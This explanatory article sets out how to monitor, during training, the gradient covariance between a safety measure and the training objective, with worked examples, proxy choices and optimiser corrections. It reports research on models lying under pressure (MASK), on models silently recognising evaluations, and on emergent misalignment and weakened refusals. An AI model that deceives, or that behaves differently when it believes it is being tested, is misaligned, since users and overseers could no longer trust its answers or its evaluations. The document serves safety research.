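# Monitoring the covariance between safety properties and the training objective during training

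## The quantity being monitored and why it predicts change

Covariance monitoring is a proposed way to warn developers early when training a neural network for one goal may change other properties they want it to keep, such as refusing harmful requests or answering honestly. It is mainly intended for large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots. For example, training a model further on computer code to improve its coding may strengthen its refusals, weaken them or leave them unchanged.

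Developers usually check whether training has changed a model's safety by pausing at intervals, giving the model harmful requests and counting the refusals. Covariance monitoring instead compares, at each step, the direction in which training is about to move the model with the direction that would make it safer. The sign of the result predicts whether the update will raise or lower safety. This result is available before developers apply the update, so they can anticipate damage that testing would detect only afterward.

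### Weights, loss and the gradient step

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Large language models have billions of them. We write w for the full list of a network's weights. For fixed inputs, the weights determine the outputs, so any number computed from those outputs is a function of w.

Training lowers the loss L(w), which for a language model is typically the average negative log-probability the model assigns to the correct next token. The safety measure s(w) is higher when the model is safer. It could be, for example, the log-probability of a refusal in reply to a fixed set of harmful requests.

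The gradient of the loss, ∇L, is a list with one entry per weight. Each entry is the rate at which L changes when that weight alone increases slightly. Taken together the entries form a direction in the space of all weights, the one in which the loss rises fastest, and training therefore moves the opposite way:

w_new = w − η∇L(w)

This is a plain gradient step. The learning rate η is a small positive number that sets how far the weights move. A training run repeats the step thousands of times and computes a fresh gradient each time.

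The safety measure also has a gradient, ∇s, which points in the direction of weight change that raises s fastest. The inner product of the two gradients, ∇s·∇L, is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. It is positive when the gradients point broadly the same way, negative when they point broadly opposite ways, and zero when they are at right angles.

### The first-order identity

Suppose the steps are so small that the weights move continuously. Mathematicians call this idealisation gradient flow, and its equation of motion is dw/dt = −∇L. The chain rule of calculus gives the resulting change in s: multiply the sensitivity of s to each weight by the speed of that weight, and sum over the weights. That is ds/dt = ∇s·(dw/dt), and substituting the equation of motion yields

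ds/dt = −∇s·∇L

The right-hand side is the gradient covariance. When it is positive, training is raising the safety measure s. When it is negative, the weight updates that reduce the loss also lower s, which is called gradient conflict. Replacing s with L gives dL/dt = −|∇L|², which is never positive, so the same identity explains why gradient descent lowers the loss. There is no such guarantee for s, because the inner product of two different gradients can have either sign.

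Real training takes finite steps. A Taylor expansion around the current weights gives the change over one of them:

s(w − η∇L) − s(w) = −η∇s·∇L + terms of order η²

The prediction is "first-order" because it keeps only the part proportional to the step size.

A model with two weights illustrates the arithmetic. Let ∇s = (0.5, −0.2), ∇L = (0.3, 0.4) and η = 0.1. The inner product is 0.5 × 0.3 + (−0.2) × 0.4 = 0.07, so the gradient covariance is −0.07 and the predicted change in s is −0.007. Calculating the effect of each weight separately gives the same result. The step moves the weights by (−0.03, −0.04). The change in the first weight lowers s by 0.015 and the change in the second raises it by 0.008, for a net change of −0.007. The step also reduces the loss by about 0.025, so a developer who watched only the loss would see steady progress.

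Each reading covers one step. Under gradient flow, the total change in s over a run is the integral of the gradient covariance over time. In ordinary training, it is approximately the sum of the readings, each multiplied by the learning rate. In the example, a hundred steps would lower s by 0.7 if both gradients stayed constant, but they change because each step changes the weights at which the next gradients are computed. A brief negative reading may have no lasting effect, while a slightly negative one that persists for thousands of steps can add up to a large drop in s.

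### Why the inner product is a covariance

In statistics, a covariance describes how two quantities vary together across a population, and a single set of weights is not a population. Random noise can create one. Add to every weight an independent random nudge with mean zero and variance σ², and record s and −L for each nudged copy of the model. If ε is the list of nudges and σ is small, s changes by about ∇s·ε and −L by about −∇L·ε. Because the nudges are independent and equally large in every direction (isotropic, in the technical term), the products of different entries average to zero and each squared entry averages to σ². What remains is

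Cov(s, −L) ≈ −σ²∇s·∇L

This is the gradient covariance multiplied by σ². In the two-weight example with σ = 0.01, it is −0.000007, so random nudges that improve the training objective tend to lower safety. Gradient descent systematically moves the weights in the direction that improves the objective, which lowers safety too.

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, trace a model's behaviour back to its training examples by sampling weights near the trained model. Across these samples, they compute the covariance between the loss on one training example and any other quantity of interest. Under a Gaussian approximation, the leading term of this covariance is the product of the two gradients with a matrix between them. The matrix is the inverse of the sum of the loss's curvature and a constant. Replacing it with σ²I, where I is the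 identity matrix, gives the formula above. The next terms involve curvature and shrink as σ⁴, so the gradient term dominates for small noise unless the gradients' inner product is close to zero.

However, the covariance also depends on the matrix in the middle. Kreer and colleagues favour samples that keep the loss low, so their perturbations are wide in directions where the loss is flat and narrow where it is steep. The resulting covariance can differ in sign from the plain inner product. It measures how the trained model would differ if one example had counted for more in training. Isotropic noise is the right choice for predicting the effect of the next plain gradient step.

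### Price's equation and the neural tangent covariance

Evolutionary biologists have used a covariance to predict change since 1970, when George Price published the equation that carries his name. Let z be some trait of the members of a population and ω their relative fitness, the number of offspring each leaves divided by the average number. The change in the mean of z over one generation is

Δz̄ = Cov(ω, z) + E(ω Δz)

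Here E stands for the population average. The covariance term measures selection, which makes traits associated with having more offspring more common. The other term, transmission, covers differences between parents and their offspring. Suppose half the plants in a field are 10 cm tall and leave one offspring each, while the other half are 20 cm tall and leave three. If offspring match their parents, mean height rises from 15 cm to 17.5 cm, and this 2.5 cm increase equals the covariance of height with relative fitness. If every offspring is 1 cm shorter than its parent, transmission contributes −1 cm and the mean rises by only 1.5 cm. Transmission can even outweigh selection. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) applies the equation to fitness itself and concludes that mean fitness is sure to rise only when mutation rates are very low.

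This works even if height is only correlated with whatever causes success. Similarly, a training objective that doesn't measure refusals can still change them.

*Price's equation for neural networks*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong from 2022 or earlier, carries the idea over to gradient descent. It starts from a continuous-time version with the selection term alone, in which the rate of change of a trait x equals its genetic covariance with fitness. That covariance is itself a product of three factors: the gradient of the trait with respect to the genes, the covariance matrix of the genes, and the gradient of fitness with respect to the genes. For a network, the post defines the neural tangent covariance of two quantities a and b as

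ntcov(a, b) = ∇a·∇b

If we treat U = −L as fitness, any property x of the network then obeys dx/dt = ntcov(x, U). The gradient covariance is ntcov(x, U) with the safety measure as x. The formula no longer contains the gene covariance matrix, which is equivalent to setting that matrix to the identity. Gradient descent therefore changes x as selection would in a population where every weight varies equally and independently, which is the same population that the isotropic noise created.

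The post makes explicit idealisations, including that training has an exact measure of the full gradient. It gives the example of an agent that earns reward by approaching juice. If the agent sees juice with frequency f and approaches it with probability a, the reward is fa, and a grows at the rate f × ntcov(a, a). The last factor is the sensitivity of the behaviour to the weights, and it can be tiny. In a discussion under the post, a one-weight model in which the probability p is a logistic function of the weight gives ntcov(p, p) = p²(1 − p)², which is 0.0625 at p = 0.5 and about 0.0001 at p = 0.01. Training barely changes the probability of an action that the model almost never takes, even if the action would earn a high reward. A reading near zero can therefore mean that a probability is stuck near 0 or 1, rather than that training and safety are unrelated.

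The post argues by analogy. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, gives a derivation. Frank begins with a population of parameter vectors θ, each with a relative fitness, and regresses fitness on the parameters. The selection term then becomes

Cov(ω, θ) = M f

where M is the covariance matrix of the parameters across the population and f is the list of regression slopes. As the population contracts around a single vector, the slopes converge to the ordinary gradient of performance. M ceases to be a fact about a population and becomes a choice that the designer of the algorithm makes. Plain gradient descent corresponds to M = ηI. The chain rule turns an update of M f into a change in s of about ∇s·(M f), and with f = −∇L this is −η∇s·∇L once more. Other optimisers, such as the widely used Adam, choose a different M and add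 momentum.

*Geometric framework for biological evolution* (2026) reaches a similar correspondence from the Lande equation, which is what biologists call selection of the form M f. It treats that equation as gradient ascent on fitness, rescaled by the covariance of the traits, with stochastic gradient descent as a special case.

The link to genetics explains where the word "covariance" comes from and shows which matrix has to change when the optimiser changes. Frank explicitly presents the law as a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis, and Price's equation is true by definition of its terms. The link is therefore not evidence that an alarm built on the quantity would give useful warning, which only experiments can settle.

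The population can also consist of a model's answers. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) derive Price's equation for this case in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, with an answer's "fitness" defined as its probability after a training update divided by its probability before. This version is the natural one for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own answers.

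### The empirical neural tangent kernel

A single inner product says whether safety will move, and leaves open which training examples are responsible. An object called the empirical neural tangent kernel (eNTK) breaks the total down. For a network with one output f, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines it as the table of inner products

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′)

for all pairs of inputs, at the current weights. An entry measures how similarly the outputs on the two inputs respond to a very small change in the weights. The word "empirical" separates this table, which belongs to an actual network at an actual moment, from the theoretical kernel of an infinitely wide network.

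*Equivariant Neural Tangent Kernels* (2024) writes out the consequence for training: under gradient flow, the output on any input changes in proportion to a sum over the training examples, and each term is a kernel entry multiplied by the derivative of the loss with respect to the output on that example. The gradient covariance follows by one more use of the chain rule. Let a₁, a₂, … be the anchor set, the fixed examples from which s is computed, and let x₁, x₂, … be the training examples. Then

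−∇s·∇L = −Σⱼ Σᵢ (∂s/∂f(aⱼ)) K(aⱼ, xᵢ) (∂L/∂f(xᵢ))

The monitored quantity is a weighted sum of the kernel entries between anchors and training examples. Each entry is multiplied by two weights: how sensitive the safety property is to the model's output on the anchor, and how strongly training pushes the model's output on the training example.

Suppose there is one anchor, whose output raises s at rate 1, and two training examples, A and B. The kernel entry for A is 0.8, and training pushes A's output down (∂L/∂f = 0.5). The entry for B is 0.1, and training pushes B's output up (∂L/∂f = −0.5). The sum is −0.40 + 0.05 = −0.35, so A's effect dominates. If B's entry were also 0.8, the sum would be zero despite two strong, opposite effects.

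A language model outputs a score for each item in its vocabulary, so every kernel entry is a matrix. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, study how learning one example changes a language model's predictions on others. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, apply that framework to over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as "How to kill a python process". They trained three models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. The two larger models then refused more than 90% of harmful requests, but the models also refused over 20% of the harmless ones that sounded dangerous.

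To explain the spill-over, Lu and colleagues tracked the size of the kernel between 25 harmful, 25 dangerous-sounding and 25 ordinary prompts throughout training. The entries between harmful and dangerous-sounding prompts stayed high, so training the models to refuse the harmful prompts also made them more likely to refuse the dangerous-sounding ones. When they first trained the models to tell the two groups apart, which their analysis predicts will shrink those entries, over-refusal fell and most of the safety gain remained. This supports the kernel account, although such training may change more than the kernel. The measurements are limited as a model for monitoring because they cover only the first token of each answer and use the magnitude of the kernel matrix, which lacks the sign that a monitor needs.

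The blog notes *Fruit of Preterition* point out that, when mutations are equally likely in every direction, the neural tangent kernel is identical to the matrix biologists use to convert selection pressure into change across several traits.

The kernel can change as the weights change. *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* (2022) describes this as a change in the network's notion of similarity. The change may be modest in fine-tuning, the further training of an already capable model. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) relies on a finding by Ren and Sutherland that the relative influence of one example on others stays roughly stable. A forecast many steps ahead depends on this stability, but a monitor that recomputes the gradients at each step does not.

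### Covariance, cosine and correlations across models

The size of the gradient covariance depends on units. Summing s over a hundred anchors instead of averaging makes it a hundred times larger, even though the model is the same. Many researchers therefore report the gradient cosine, which is the inner product of the two gradients divided by the product of their lengths and always lies between −1 and 1. In the two-weight example, the lengths are about 0.54 and 0.5, so the cosine is 0.07 / 0.27, or about 0.26, which corresponds to an angle of about 75 degrees.

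Under small isotropic noise, the cosine equals the correlation between s and L, and the inner product corresponds to their covariance. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, use both forms for the losses on pairs of inputs, and note that rescaling the loss changes the covariance but not the correlation. They also tested two skills that share few mechanisms, using a small network trained on modular addition and modular division. Covariances between the two tasks clustered tightly around zero, while those within a task were much larger.

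The cosine leaves out the size of the effect. If both gradients in the example were a hundred times shorter, the cosine would still be 0.26, but the predicted change in s would be ten thousand times smaller. How to interpret a cosine also depends on the number of weights. Two random directions in a billion dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.00003 in magnitude, so even a cosine near zero may be far from chance. The covariance should be used to predict how much safety will change, and the cosine to compare directions when gradient lengths vary.

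The sign is easy to misread because its meaning depends on how safety is measured. A positive cosine between ∇s and ∇L, as in the example, means that training conflicts with safety, because training moves against ∇L. Many studies replace s with a safety loss, which is lower when the model is safer, and this reverses the sign. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), for example, correlates the loss on a training example with the loss on a target behaviour under local noise, so a positive value means that the two losses tend to fall together. It treats each value as local to its checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from one moment of training), so it compares alternatives at the same checkpoint before checking whether the difference persists over training.

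The gradient covariance describes how the next update will change the model being trained, which a correlation of benchmark scores across different models does not. An analyst might plot capability scores against safety scores for fifty finished models and find that the more capable models are also safer. These models differ in developer, data and safety training, and the correlation may exist only because the leading companies have larger safety budgets. The gradient covariance could still be negative at every step of every model's last round of fine-tuning.

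### What the identity assumes

The identity is exact for gradient flow and approximate otherwise. The approximation requires small steps because the omitted terms grow with η², the square of the learning rate. Halving the learning rate halves the predicted change and cuts the leading error to a quarter. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) derives the one-step formula for models that handle images and text, and drops those terms only for a sufficiently small learning rate. When the first-order term is close to zero, even small omitted terms can determine the sign of the actual change.

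A monitor takes a new linear approximation at every training step, and each one needs to hold only until the next step. This is a weaker requirement than a related one in the theory of fine-tuning, that a single linear approximation around the starting weights hold for the whole run. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier work had only hypothesised that fine-tuning stays close to such an approximation, and shows that a penalty on moving away from the original model can keep it close.

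The formula also holds only for the update it assumes. Training normally estimates ∇L from a small random batch of examples, and an update on one batch can raise s even when an update on the full training set would lower it. The identity still holds for that step if the batch gradient replaces ∇L. With the full gradient, it gives the average effect over possible batches. An optimiser that rescales or accumulates gradients moves the weights in a different direction, so the inner product should use the actual movement of the weights.

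Finally, s must be differentiable, meaning that a very small change in the weights produces a proportionate change in s. The log-probability of a fixed refusal meets this condition, but the share of harmful requests that a model answers, counted from its most likely replies, does not. That share stays constant while the weights shift and then jumps when one reply flips from refusal to compliance. Its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, and a monitor built directly on it would read zero until the jump.

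## Choosing a safety measure to differentiate

A refusal rate is a count over sampled replies, so it has no useful gradient. The same is true of honesty scores, which usually come from a judge model that reads the replies. The probability that a model refuses does vary smoothly with its weights, but calculating it exactly would mean summing the probabilities of every possible refusal, and a judge's yes-or-no verdict can't be differentiated in the ordinary way. A monitor therefore needs a proxy that the network computes directly and that tends to change with the behaviour.

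### The log-probability of a refusal

The simplest stand-in fixes a refusal r for each harmful prompt x in the anchor set and averages its log-probability:

s(w) = mean of log p(r | x)

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so log p(r | x) is the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens in r, each given x and the tokens before it. Computing this sum requires no sampling, and the training code can already compute its gradient.

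A model can refuse in many ways. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, used the log-probability of "I can't" as a stand-in for refusal in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model. When they fitted a linear model to this score, the best cut-off between refused and answered prompts was often near −28, a probability below one in a trillion. They explain that the score is very low even for prompts the model refuses. Such a score may still rank prompts, but it is a poor measure of how often the model refuses.

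Including more refusal phrases helps. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) sums the probabilities of a list of standard refusals. This sum favours short phrases because each extra token lowers a phrase's probability, so the paper also takes the best-scoring phrase and divides its log-probability by its length. In a monitor, the gradient of this second score would depend only on the best-scoring phrase and would jump when another phrase overtook it.

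*Steering to Say No* (2026) looks only at the first token of the reply:

s(x) = log Σ p(t) over refusal tokens − log Σ p(t) over all other tokens

The score based on refusal tokens, which include "Sorry" and "I", registers shifts too small to turn an answer into a refusal. However, "I" also begins "I can help with that", so training a model to write in the first person could raise the score without producing more refusals.

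### The margin between two responses

A margin compares a refusal with a compliant response to the same prompt:

s(w) = mean of [log p(refusal | x) − log p(compliance | x)]

Some changes affect both responses. For example, if training makes a model more likely to reply in computer code, the model becomes less likely to write either sentence, and the subtraction removes much of that shift.

The margin doesn't account for any other reply, though. Suppose a model gives the fixed refusal with probability 0.6 and the fixed compliant response with probability 0.2, and training lowers these to 0.3 and 0.05. The margin rises from 1.10 to 1.79 even though the refusal is now half as likely. The remaining 0.65 of the probability may include harmful answers worded differently from the fixed compliant response.

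*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) trained two models solely to refuse, using direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour a preferred response over a rejected one. Refusal rates on the training prompts instead fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, and training lowered the probability of the preferred refusals as well as the rejected ones. A monitor should therefore record both terms of the margin between preferred and rejected responses, and developers should check that the "unsafe" response is actually unsafe.

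The usual proxy for honesty has the same form, but uses a true and a false answer to a question instead of a refusal and a compliant response. It has the same blind spot, and it also rises when the model learns the fact without becoming more honest.

### Distance from a trusted model

Developers who already have a model they trust can measure how far the new model has moved from it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two probability distributions and is zero only when they are identical. The safety measure is its negative:

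s(w) = −mean of KL(P_ref(· | x) ‖ P_w(· | x))

In *SafeGrad*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) use this divergence in a fine-tuning method that removes the part of an update that conflicts with safety. They use the original safety-trained model as the reference, with 100 anchor examples. They argue that the log-probability of a refusal is a sparse signal because it concerns only the chosen tokens, whereas the divergence compares the probabilities of all possible tokens.

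This measure counts every departure from the reference model as a loss of safety. A model scores worse even if it learns to refuse more politely or corrects the reference's mistakes. If the reference is the starting model, the measure also begins at its maximum, where its gradient is zero, so the first covariance reading is zero whatever the training data contain. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) uses the fact that the gradient vanishes at such a point.

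### Projection on a trait direction

The remaining candidate looks inside the network, at its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a prompt. Researchers have found directions in these activations that correspond to traits such as refusal or flattery. If v is such a direction and a(x; w) the activations on prompt x, the measure is

s(w) = mean of v·a(x; w)

with the sign of v chosen so that higher means safer. Its gradient is Jᵀv for each prompt, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the activations with respect to the weights.

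Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) use this gradient in *Concept Influence* to find the training examples responsible for a trait. They argue that the gradient for a single response tends to pick out examples with similar wording, whatever their meaning. To test this, they removed from four datasets the examples that most increased an "evil" trait, then retrained Qwen2.5-7B. Selecting examples with the trait direction worked better than selecting them with the loss on test responses. Because their scores include a correction for curvature, this result supports using the plain inner product only indirectly.

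A direction estimated before training can become outdated as the model changes. *RefusalGuard* (Asif and Mohammadi Amiri, 2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on only ten harmful examples and compared its refusal directions before and after. Activations on harmful prompts moved away from the original directions, and the re-estimated directions also differed from the originals. A monitor that keeps v fixed would capture only the first change.

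A direction can also shift during training without having much effect on the model's behaviour. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as giving bad medical advice, makes a model behave harmfully in unrelated areas. They selected candidate directions that had shifted during fine-tuning and whose meaning suggested a link to misalignment, then added each to the activations of a well-behaved model. Only 20% caused misalignment, and the size of the shift did not correlate with the strength of the effect. Before differentiating a projection onto v, developers should run the same test to check that v influences the behaviour.

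### Why rare behaviours give almost no signal

The choice between a probability, its logarithm and a margin matters most when a behaviour is very rare or nearly certain. Suppose a single score z, called a logit, controls the probability p of a behaviour:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Differentiating gives dp/dz = e^(−z) / (1 + e^(−z))², which equals p(1 − p). By the chain rule,

∇p = p(1 − p)∇z

The factor p(1 − p) shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1, which is called saturation. Taking the logarithm of p divides the gradient by p, leaving (1 − p)∇z. The logit, log p − log(1 − p), has gradient ∇z with no extra factor.

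| Probability p | Factor for p | Factor for log p | Factor for the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 1 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 1 |

If ∇z stays the same, the gradient of p is about 2,500 times weaker at p = 0.0001 than at p = 0.5. Taking the logarithm fixes this for rare behaviours but not for nearly certain ones. If a well-trained model refuses a plainly harmful request with probability 0.9999, for example, the log-probability of refusing is as flat as the probability itself. The log-probability of complying still has a strong gradient, as does the margin, which equals the logit when refusal and compliance are the only two possible replies. In the same two-reply case, the derivative of the negative KL divergence with respect to z is p_ref − p, which is zero at the start and grows as the model drifts.

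A strong gradient doesn't mean the behaviour is about to change. Raising the logit by 1 from p = 0.0001 increases the probability only to about 0.00027, and reaching 0.5 would take a rise of about 9.2. Developers can see movement in the logit long before a behavioural test could detect it, but they have to convert the logit back into a probability to judge how much the movement matters.

Using the logit as a stand-in also changes only one of the two gradients in the inner product. When a rare action earns the reward, as in the juice example, the gradient of the training loss still has its own factor of p(1 − p), so the logit-based reading is small, as it should be.

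### Building the anchor set

A margin needs a safe and an unsafe response to each prompt. Ideally the two are similar in length and style, so that they differ mainly in safety.

The format of the prompts matters too. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova et al., 2026) rewrote multiple-choice questions about biological, chemical and cyber weapons as open questions with the same content. Llama-3.1-8B refused many of the open versions and Qwen3-8B far fewer, but both models almost never refused the multiple-choice versions. They also chose the right letter about as often on questions they had refused in open form as on those they never refused. The instruction to answer with a letter suppressed the refusals. Multiple-choice anchors would therefore measure what a model knows about weapons and miss changes in its willingness to refuse.

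Developers must also decide which tokens of a response to count, because safety training mostly changes the opening. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen et al., 2025) found that the KL divergence between a safety-trained Llama model and its base model on harmful prompts fell from about 1.8 at the first tokens to about 0.5 later on. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai et al., 2026) explains this by saturation. Once a reply has begun "Sorry, I cannot", even a model without safety training can predict much of the rest. The paper proves that if the next token has a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of the next-token probabilities is smaller than a constant times √(2ε). Later tokens in its measurements often had probabilities around 0.5, so real text is less predictable than the proof assumes and the effect is a matter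 of degree.

Counting only the first few tokens of a reply has an advantage, because most of the safety signal lies there and incidental wording adds less noise, but it misses failures that begin later. In a test by Bach and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied 47.5% of the time when given the first four tokens of a harmful reply. Developers can cover this case with anchors in which a harmful reply has already begun and the safe continuation breaks it off.

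For a model that reasons before it decides, a safety measure should include the token that states the decision rather than rely on the opening of the response. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a request before deciding, and the difference this safety training makes spreads across the assessment and peaks near that token.

A small anchor set may be enough for refusal. *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared the gradient from a single refusal example with the average gradient from a set of 256. The main directions of the two overlapped by between 0.75 and 0.94 (on a scale from 0 to 1) across four models. This measure ignores the sign and size of the gradients, so one example could still give a different reading from the full set.

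The choice of example also matters. Zhang and colleagues repaired a damaged model by training it on a single refusal. A general refusal cut the model's rate of compliance with harmful requests from 95.2% to between 0 and 0.3%, but a refusal about malware cut it only to 16.4%. A few dozen varied prompts are a more cautious choice, and measuring each half of them separately shows whether the readings agree. Researchers use similar anchor sets to search harmless-looking training data for examples that would weaken refusals.

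Fixed responses can also become outdated during training. If training changes a model's usual refusal from "I can't help with that" to "That isn't something I'll do", the log-probability of the old sentence falls while the refusal rate stays the same. Developers can periodically sample new replies and replace the old responses with those that a judge labels as refusals. Each replacement changes the definition of s, so they should compute both the old and new versions for a while. They should also keep the original set, because a model that has stopped refusing produces no new refusals to sample.

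### Whether safety has its own directions in the weights

If safety occupied its own small region of weight space, a monitor could track only that region. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such a region in five Llama and Qwen models. They subtracted the weights of each base model from those of its safety-trained version and extracted the directions that accounted for most of the difference. They then fine-tuned the safety-trained models on either mathematics problems or harmful answers.

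Neither kind of training was more concentrated in the supposed safety directions than the other. These directions had an unusually strong effect on behaviour, but which behaviour they affected depended on the training data. Keeping only the part of an update along them preserved more mathematical skill after training on mathematics, and more harmfulness after training on harmful data, than keeping an equal share along random directions. When the researchers trained on a mixture of the two and removed these directions from the update, harmfulness and mathematical accuracy fell together. In the ordinary safety-trained models, the main directions of the mathematics update overlapped most with those of the harmful update. In models that the researchers had fine-tuned only on safe answers, they overlapped most with those of the safety update. Activations on harmful and harmless prompts overlapped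 in a similar way.

Zhang and colleagues found that the top 20 directions in each weight matrix held between 86% and 95% of the safety gradient's squared size. The two results are compatible, since a gradient can be concentrated in a few directions that other tasks use too.

Covariance monitoring doesn't require a separate safety region, because the inner product of two gradients is well defined however much they overlap. The overlap measure of Ponkshe and colleagues ignores sign, so it can't show whether mathematics training raises or lowers safety. But their result makes a reading harder to interpret. If safety shares its directions with general learning, ordinary training will often produce a non-zero reading, for instance by making all well-formed replies more likely. Developers can check for this by computing the same quantity on harmless prompts with ordinary answers. A change that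 appears equally in both sets probably has little to do with safety.

### Why honesty is harder than refusal

A refusal can be identified from the text alone, but judging whether an answer is honest also requires knowing what the model believes. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define a lie as a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes in order to get someone else to accept it. They put each model in a situation that rewarded a false statement, such as writing a misleading press release, and then asked it neutral questions to establish what it believed. None of the leading models they report was clearly honest in more than 46% of cases. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

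The margin between true and false answers to factual questions mostly tracks how much a model knows, so it would rise as the model learned more, even if the model also became more willing to lie. A better anchor set would follow the MASK design. It would keep only questions on which the model has a stable belief, then put the model under pressure to lie and measure the margin between a statement that matches the belief and one that contradicts it. Training can change beliefs as well as honesty, so developers would need to recheck the beliefs whenever they renewed the anchors.

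Models may also recognise the questions as a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) examined the written reasoning of Qwen3.5-27B. The model identified the question as a test question in 43% of cases on TruthfulQA, a popular set of questions about common misconceptions, against 0.5% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. On HarmBench, the model more often suspected that someone was evaluating it (14% against 2.5%), so refusal anchors have this problem too. A gradient computed on questions that the model recognises as tests describes how training will change its answers to tests, which may differ from its answers to users.

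Models often recognise a test without mentioning it, so discarding the anchors that a model calls tests would not be enough. Donnelly and colleagues cite a UK AI Security Institute finding that Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time when asked afterwards, but mentioned them spontaneously 2.3% of the time. The figures for its predecessor were 12.5% and 11.0%. Donnelly and colleagues then trained a version of Qwen to add a particular symbol to its answer whenever it recognised a test, but none of the methods they tried could reliably predict the symbol from the model's activations.

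## Estimating the gradient covariance in a training run

Each covariance estimate requires two gradients, and training already computes one of them. At each step, backpropagation computes the gradient of the loss and stores it in memory as one number per weight, just before the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) updates the weights. A monitor also computes the gradient of the safety measure at the same weights and multiplies the two gradients together.

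### The basic procedure

1. Run the usual forward and backward pass on the training batch. Wait until the training code has combined the gradients from all processors, and call the result g.
2. Leave the weights unchanged, run the model on the anchor set, compute s and backpropagate from it. Store this gradient, ∇s, separately. Many frameworks add each new gradient to the previous one, and the model would then train on the anchors.
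3. For each layer, multiply the two gradients entry by entry, add up the products and reverse the sign. The sum over all layers is the gradient covariance for this batch.
4. Log the total, the value for each layer, the lengths of both gradients, s itself and the learning rate.
5. Let the optimiser update the weights from g alone.
6. Repeat every k steps.

Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, should stay off in step 2. Otherwise s changes from one reading to the next even if the weights don't.

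The layer values add up exactly to the total because an inner product is a sum over weights. They are worth logging because a strongly positive layer and a strongly negative one can cancel, leaving a total near zero. One layer can also dominate the total. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (Lin, 2025) found that the layers' kernels differed in size by orders of magnitude in a small transformer without layer normalisation, so the total mostly reflected the largest.

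### Correcting for the optimiser

The procedure above predicts the effect of a plain gradient step, and developers rarely train language models with plain gradient steps. Whatever the optimiser does, the first-order change in s is

Δs ≈ ∇s·Δw

where Δw is the actual change in the weights. For a plain step, Δw = −ηg, and the formula reduces to the learning rate times the gradient covariance.

The correction can reverse the sign of the predicted change in safety, s. In the two-weight example, ∇s = (0.5, −0.2), the training gradient is (0.3, 0.4) and η = 0.1, so a plain step changes s by −0.007. If an adaptive optimiser multiplies the second coordinate of the step by 4, the weights move by (−0.03, −0.16) instead of (−0.03, −0.04), and s changes by −0.015 + 0.032 = +0.017.

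Adam rescales every coordinate in this way. It keeps two running averages for each weight:

m = β₁m_previous + (1 − β₁)g

v = β₂v_previous + (1 − β₂)g²

The update is Δw = −ηm / (√v + ε), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v gives larger steps to weights whose recent gradients were small. Early in a run, Adam also corrects the averages m and v for having started at zero.

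*In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters. It predicted the effect of individual training examples on a validation loss and compared the predictions with the effects of real one-step Adam updates. Predictions that used Adam's update had a correlation of 0.999 with the measured effects, while those that assumed a plain gradient step had a correlation of 0.84. If both predicted and measured effects were normally distributed around zero, a correlation of 0.84 would mean the wrong sign for about 18% of examples. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.11, but that figure appears to compare scores from separate runs with the two optimisers. The weights in those runs follow different paths, so the figure is not a good measure of the error in a single reading.

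Old gradients still move the weights through the average m, which is called momentum. With the common setting β₁ = 0.9, the current batch supplies only a tenth of m. In the example, the inner product of ∇s with the current gradient is 0.07. If the inner product of ∇s with the previous average was −0.05, its inner product with the new average is 0.9 × (−0.05) + 0.1 × 0.07 = −0.038. Without Adam's rescaling, s would then rise by about 0.0038, although the current gradient alone would lower it.

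Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, regardless of the data. In AdamW, the usual variant of Adam, it adds −ηλw to the update, where λ sets the strength of the decay. This changes s by −ηλ∇s·w. If the two weights in the example are 2 and 1 and λ = 0.1, decay alone lowers s by 0.008, more than the plain gradient step does. A monitor that uses only the loss gradient misses this change.

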